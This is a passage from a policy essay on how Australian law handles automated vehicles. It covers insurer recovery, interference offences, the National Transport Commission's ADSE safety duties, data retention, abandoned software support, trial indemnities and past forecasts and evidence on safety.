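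The main objection is that recovery only moves the problem of proof to the insurer, which has to show why the car failed to recognise the pedestrian and needs the company's data to do so. The Australian Insurance Law Association (AILA) adds that fault-based schemes assume an insured human driver, which can limit an insurer's right to take over the victim's claim and pursue the wrongdoer. An expert dispute about software could also cost more than the compensation for a broken leg. The Commission recognised this danger, and one of its principles is to minimise litigation between insurers and those at fault.

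Better records would make recovery cheaper. Brady and Tranter recommended that companies keep their vehicles' data for seven years, well beyond the usual three-year limit for personal injury claims. The Commission had also considered a reinsurance pool in 2018. A pool shares costs among its contributors, which avoids a dispute over each crash but also means careful companies help pay for careless ones.

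An insurer is better placed than an injured pedestrian to carry on such a dispute, which is a reason to pay victims first and recover the money later. However, the ministers required a review of recovery rights before cover could be extended to victims. That order is understandable, because insurers do not want new liabilities that they cannot pass on. But it delays the pedestrian's claim until there is an agreement about money that will not go to her.

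### Offences for interference

If an outsider takes control of a car, the occupant and the manufacturer may both be blameless. In 2016 Tranter went through Queensland's Criminal Code and found several offences that could apply to the outsider.

| Section | Conduct it covers | Maximum prison term given in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 408E | Using a restricted computer without its controller's consent | 2 to 10 years |
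| 319 | Endangering the safe use of a vehicle, with intent to injure or endanger someone in it | Life |
| 408A | Using a vehicle without the consent of the person in lawful possession | 7 years, or 10 if the aim was a serious crime |
| 355 | Depriving someone of their liberty | 3 years |
| 354 | Kidnapping, which requires an intent to gain something | 7 years |

Section 408E sets out the basic hacking offence. Tranter expected an automated car to count as a "restricted" computer because manufacturers already use encryption to keep people out of its software. Gaining access would then be enough for guilt, even without malice. The more serious versions of the offence involve damage or detriment, but Tranter read the definitions as limited to financial harm, so they would not suit a deliberate crash well.

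Section 319 fits better, since it was meant for acts like cutting a brake line. But it requires proof of an intent to injure or endanger, and Tranter found a record of only one conviction. Tranter also suggested that the outsider might be "operating" the car dangerously under section 328A. That argument is stronger than it appears from Tranter's quotation of the section, because the section also covers interfering with a vehicle's operation.

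Tranter concluded that the offences were adequate but hard to enforce, because police have to identify the hacker, who may be in another country, and gather evidence that will stand up in court. A pedestrian hit by a hacked car in a fault-based state may have no careless driver or identifiable hacker to sue, so she too needs the insurance reform.

Brady, the road safety researcher Andry Rakotonirainy and Tranter extended the inquiry to federal law in *Commonwealth Criminal Law and Interference with Automated Vehicles*. They argue that the Commonwealth's cybercrime offences "appear able to apply" to various forms of interference. The abstract in the *Criminal Law Journal*'s *Crim LJ Vol 45 No 5 Contents* (2021) describes three scenarios: someone interferes with an ADS to cause harm, someone uploads harmful software without knowing what it contains, and a third party installs spyware. The second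 scenario is the hardest case for their argument, because serious offences usually depend on what the accused knew or intended.

Three years later, Brady and Tranter nevertheless asked for specific offences that would deter as strongly as possible. They also wanted legislation to declare an ADS a "restricted computer" and to cover interference with its communications. The two positions are compatible, because the defence can still argue that an offence that probably applies does not. With a declaration, prosecutors would not have to prove in each case that a car's computer qualifies.

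New offences could also cover people whom hacking law may miss. Section 408E depends on the consent of the computer's controller, and it is unclear whether the controller of a privately owned car is its owner or the company that runs its software. An owner who reactivates a system that the company has switched off might therefore commit no offence under that section. The Commission's 2024 paper lists such reactivation, unauthorised repairs and hacking among the dangers the Commission wanted to address. It proposed to put interference offences in both state law and the new Automated Vehicle Safety Law. The Commonwealth was still developing that law in October 2026, according to Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026). The Federal Chamber of Automotive Industries, or FCAI (2021), had supported an interference offence but thought the Commission's earlier version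 too limited.

The Commission's list of possible dangers includes unintentional acts, and even repairs to ordinary parts that affect the safety of an ADS. A broadly drafted offence covering these dangers could catch a home mechanic who keeps an old car running. In remote communities, where the nearest authorised repairer may be hundreds of kilometres away, it could give police another reason to charge people over the state of their cars.

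## The National Transport Commission's reforms and Tranter's responses

In 2016, Tranter proposed that the person who switches on the automation should count as the driver. Since 2018, Australia's transport ministers have planned to hold a company responsible for the driving instead. Tranter now supports their plan, but he has one major concern about what happens to the car when the company is gone.

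### From principle to draft law

The Commission and Australia's governments have worked on the reform since 2016. *Automated vehicle safety reforms* (2024), a consultation paper by the National Transport Commission and the federal transport department, traces the main decisions. In May 2018, ministers agreed on a purpose-built national law and agreed that some entity must be responsible for the driving whenever an automated driving system is engaged. That November, they chose to check new vehicles under the Commonwealth's existing vehicle standards law. Checks at the point of sale cannot cover later software updates, and in June 2020 ministers agreed to add the Automated Vehicle Safety Law (AVSL), with a regulator to supervise vehicles already on the road. The Commission set out the details in *The regulatory framework for automated vehicles in Australia* (2022), and ministers decided that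 the AVSL would be a Commonwealth law.

The dates have slipped since then. In 2023 the federal government expected the law and its regulator to start by 2026, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *2024-27 National Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Action Plan* (2023). In November 2026 the Australian Government was still developing the law. Information Age reported that Tesla gave 2029 as the expected date in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry.

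Ministers want full national readiness to follow the 2027 start in selected locations "as soon as practical thereafter", according to their *Communique for Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting* (2025). Their May 2026 communique, which has the same title, covers fuel prices, rail freight and e-mobility devices but has no item on automated vehicles. If Tesla and the ministers both meet their dates, driverless cars could carry passengers for two years before any company has the duties the AVSL would create. In the meantime, governments would have to impose similar duties through permits or the vehicle standards.

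A United Nations forum agreed on a technical regulation for automated driving systems in June 2026, and Australia plans to adopt it as a national vehicle standard.

### A company in the driver's place

Under the 2024 plan, a company that wants to sell a level 4 car in Australia would first ask the new national regulator to certify it as the automated driving system entity (ADSE) for that car's software and hardware. The ADSE must be a corporation, though it need not have designed the car. It has to show that it can pay for its responsibilities, record and share data, manage safety risks, and tell police and emergency crews how to deal with the vehicle. It also states the system's "design life", or how long it intends to support the system. Only a certified ADSE can get approval to supply the vehicle.

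The ADSE's safety duty then lasts for the whole design life. The ADSE must ensure that the ADS operates safely "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard that lets it weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against cost. It must stop the ADS from driving when it knows the system is unsafe, and report significant incidents to the regulator. The duty to obey traffic law is stricter. The ADS must comply as if it were a driver, except when a road hazard or driving emergency makes strict compliance impossible. Executives have a personal duty to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the company meets these duties.

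The states and territories will still regulate people, so they will write the rules for those who ride in automated cars. They will also adapt their registration and roadworthiness laws. Ministers agreed in June 2023 that at level 3 a "fallback-ready user" must sit in the driver's seat and take control when required. For levels 4 and 5, the National Transport Commission was still asking in 2024 whether someone who can drive must always be on board.

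Tranter's example of the blocked intersection shows how the AVSL differs from the 2016 proposal. Under the AVSL, the company would be responsible for the car entering the intersection, not the person who switched on the traffic-jam mode. That person would have to take over only when the system prompted them. The Commission reasons that people should not be responsible for risks they cannot control.

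Brady and Tranter endorsed the ADSE model in June 2024 without mentioning the earlier proposal. The change is smaller than it looks, because in 2016 they had offered the Californian definition as a remedy for "this preliminary adoption stage" and expected governments to repeal individual fault-based liability once the whole fleet was driverless. The Commission would make companies responsible from the first car, which is better because the software is newest in the early years and its users are least able to judge it then.

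Brady and Tranter also saw "clear similarities" with Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under that Act, an authorised self-driving entity must ensure the vehicle meets safety and regulatory requirements throughout its operational life, according to the British *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*. Some features require a "user-in-charge", a role similar to that of Australia's fallback-ready user. With other features, everyone on board is a passenger.

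One British agency will both approve the vehicles and authorise their self-driving features, whereas Australia would divide this work between the federal department and the new regulator. Britain passed its law after a four-year review, according to the UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*. It aims to have self-driving vehicles on the road by 2027, according to Highways News' *Government launches Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

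### Police signals, data and the word "autopilot"

Each ADSE would have to write a protocol for police and emergency services. Brady and Tranter worried about having too many protocols. An ADS that monitors for sirens and hand signals may detect one that isn't there and stop dangerously, so they preferred that police transmit a signal directly to the vehicle. But if every company designs its own protocol, an officer has to identify the software in a distant car before choosing which signal to send. They asked the regulator to encourage a few Australian standard protocols that every ADSE must adopt.

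They acknowledge that such transmissions raise security concerns. A shared protocol increases the danger in one respect, because a criminal who learned to imitate it could stop cars from many companies. A signal also would not give police the legal power to stop a car, the problem Brady and other co-authors took up in 2025.

Brady and Tranter arrived at their seven-year period for keeping data by considering who might need it. They thought traffic planners would need a year of data. People have two years to sue in family matters, three for personal injury and six for most contracts, and seven years is a common benchmark for keeping evidence that police may want. Cars may also exchange sensor readings with nearby cars to check their positions. But Brady and Tranter would delete these readings after about 30 seconds unless there was a collision.

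The remaining records would include occupants and destinations. A seven-year log of people's journeys could also help police follow their movements. Tranter's research on the policing of First Nations drivers is a reason to restrict that use. Brady and Tranter refer to existing privacy rules but propose no further limit.

Companies may also use staff who operate vehicles remotely. Brady and Tranter wanted these operators to have skills like those of remote aircraft pilots, because remote driving brings back the human error that automation is supposed to remove. They also wanted operators to work in Australia, for a clearer signal, less risk of interference and easier enforcement of liability. Enforcement is the best of these reasons, because an operator working in Australia is within reach of an Australian court. Working in Australia doesn't guarantee a short connection, since an operator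 in Sydney would be more than 3,000 kilometres from a car in Perth.

Brady and Tranter proposed that companies explain to buyers in plain language the conditions in which a car can drive itself, since people rarely read the terms they click through. They also objected to "autopilot" and "pilot" as names for level 2 features. Section 78 of the British Act allows the government to reserve certain words for automated vehicles and makes it an offence to use them for other vehicles. They thought a similar offence might help in Australia.

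A list of words dates quickly, which is the weakness Tranter found in the ban on holding a "mobile phone". Tesla brought "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to Australia the following year, and neither of their examples would have covered that name. The Australian Consumer Law can cover new names because it prohibits misleading conduct in general, and it lets buyers seek redress themselves. Brady and Tranter wanted the AVSL to confirm that the Consumer Law applies.

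### When the company goes first

Brady and Tranter had a major reservation about how the Commission's framework handles the end of a car's life. The framework requires an automated driving system to be switched off once nobody supports it, which they argued assumes that an automated driving system entity (ADSE) will last as long as its vehicles. They pointed out that General Motors had recently left Australia after a long history there, and that emerging Chinese manufacturers were using the country as an early export market. If an ADSE disappeared, even a two-year-old car would be unable to move if it had no manual controls. An ADSE that stayed might still end support after ten years, as technology companies do with old devices.

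The Commission would certify an ADSE for the design life, which the company proposes. This differs slightly from the assumption they describe. A company could propose ten years, meet every duty, and still plan from the start to abandon a car that might run for twenty. This makes the objection stronger for cars that simply grow old. The Commission had noticed the problem, since it asked in the consultation how to manage the effect on consumers of disabling an ADS. It also allows another company to take over a system, but only if one is willing.

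The last owners of an automated car would lose the most when its support ended. Earlier owners would bear some of the cost, because well-informed buyers would pay less for a car near the end of its support. But the lower price would not help the last owner reach a clinic once the car stopped working. People in remote and First Nations communities often rely on cheap cars near the end of their service life, and many have no other transport. They might first be able to afford an automated car just as its support ran out.

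Brady and Tranter cite a federal figure that 43% of registered vehicles were more than ten years old in January 2023. This shows that ten years of support would be much too short for the way Australians use cars. But the figure covers only the existing fleet, so it cannot show how many future cars will lack manual controls or who will own them.

They suggested requiring an ADSE to maintain certification for 20 years or more. This would stop a financially healthy company from planning for its vehicles to last only ten years but, as they conceded, it would not work if the company left the market. A bond would make the commitment to long-term support more credible, and in 2016 they had noted that Nevada required one from companies that tested driverless vehicles. Longer support would also raise the price of new cars, which could delay the arrival of affordable second-hand ones. Some twenty-year-old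 sensors may also be unable to meet later safety standards, even if the company is willing to update the software.

Brady and Tranter proposed that every vehicle with an ADS, whatever its level, should also be able to operate as an ordinary human-driven car. This is the most dependable remedy for an owner who can drive, because the steering wheel keeps working after the company has gone. The proposal doesn't help a blind owner or one without a licence, and Tranter's research describes how hard it is to get a licence in remote communities.

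Passengers in vehicles with manual controls could also lose the exemption from alcohol offences that the Commission favoured for dedicated automated vehicles. Requiring these controls would exclude Tesla's Cybercab, which has no pedals or steering wheel. Parliament could reduce that drawback by exempting commercial fleets, whose owners can better absorb the loss of a vehicle.

People who cannot drive would need someone to keep the software running. Brady and Tranter suggested an "ADSE of last resort" to support abandoned systems, possibly with money from licensing automated vehicles. The Commission's scheme could accommodate such a body because a newly certified entity can take over an existing ADS. But the new body would need the source code, security keys and engineers who understood the design, and it would be responsible for the safety of software it did not write. Under the 2024 plan,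 an overseas parent company may hold the relevant documents, and an Australian regulator could have trouble obtaining them after a collapse.

The regulator could ask each ADSE to lodge its code with a third party before certification. Even then, the cost of maintaining many old systems could grow without limit, and companies might leave the market more readily if others would pay to maintain their systems. A fixed period of support, long enough for owners to replace or convert their cars, would be more realistic.

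### An indemnity for trials

Brady and Tranter's advice on trials is in tension with this concern for corporate responsibility. They suggested that Australia might need "some form of blanket indemnity" to attract manufacturers, similar to the protection given to pharmaceutical companies. In the same submission, they wanted remote operators to be based in Australia, partly so that courts could hold them liable.

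Under an indemnity, the government normally reimburses a company for claims, so an injured person could still collect damages. But the company would lose much of its financial reason to prevent crashes, at the stage when its software is least tested. An indemnity could fit the ADSE model with limits that Brady and Tranter do not set: the government would share compensation costs only during an approved trial, and the company would keep its safety duties and could still face prosecution.

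They also supported interim certification for trials, which fits the model better because the regulator could attach an ADSE's duties to the certification. In its 2026 submission, Tesla asked for permits to test on public roads and faster work on the AVSL, Information Age reported. Those requests suggest that permission is a more immediate obstacle than liability.

### The timetable of 2016

Tranter and Brady expected driverless cars to arrive much sooner. Research based on seatbelts suggested that a new technology takes about 30 years to reach 90% of vehicles. They thought 15 to 20 years was more likely because cars had become cheaper and features such as automatic braking were spreading quickly. The table compares the stages they gave the New South Wales committee with events so far.

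| Forecast period | What Tranter and Brady expected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | First fully driverless vehicle available in Australia | Trials only, with none on sale |
| 2020–30 | Driverless functions spread from expensive to ordinary models | Ordinary buyers can get driver assistance that they must supervise |
| 2030–35 | Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals become increasingly available | Tesla began rolling out the Cybercab in the United States in 2026 |
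| From 2035 | A fully driverless fleet, with most road rules and licensing repealed | No national law yet |

The 2035 forecast now looks far too early. In 2021 federal forecasters expected 2.6% of new passenger vehicles to be highly or fully automated by 2030, and about half of all new vehicles by 2046, when older cars would still be on the road. The 43% figure that Brady and Tranter cited in 2024 is also evidence against a quick changeover.

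They predicted the form of the technology more accurately. They expected people to buy rides instead of cars, and the robotaxi company Waymo now operates in London, Tokyo and many American cities. Their larger mistake was thinking that the period of "quasi-driverless" cars would be very short and that regulators should focus on fully driverless ones. Australia has had ten more years of partly automated cars, and the rules for the people who supervise them have mattered throughout.

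### Evidence on safety

In 2016 Tranter and Brady wrote that they "strongly believe" driverless technology will make roads safer, because people cause a large share of crashes. In New South Wales in 2011, driver factors were present in 7,725 crashes and mechanical factors in 886. Tranter and Brady concluded that "the obvious next step is to eliminate the driver". These figures don't measure how often software would fail in the same traffic, though they accepted that malfunctions would cause some crashes.

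Better evidence now comes from Waymo, which reports that its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This supports the premise for one company's system on the roads where it operates.

Software also makes mistakes. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure. Mulcrone (2026), in *‘Like Victorian drivers’*, reported that Waymo was targeting Australia as a key market and quoted the motoring journalist James Ward's criticism that autonomous vehicles fail to account for roadworks. Brady and Tranter noted in 2024 that long distances and poor internet access could hinder trials in remote Australia, so the people who depend most on private cars may live where there is least evidence about automated ones.

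Australians can already use supervised self-driving. Tesla introduced its system in September 2025 and told the parliamentary inquiry that its cars had since travelled more than 160 million kilometres in Australia and New Zealand with the system on. The law treats the system as driver assistance, not automated driving. Tesla argues that the system has reduced the risk from tired, speeding and distracted drivers, but the distance travelled does not show how often the cars crash. Even a low crash rate would not show that the cars could safely drive alone, because it would leave out mistakes that drivers corrected in time.
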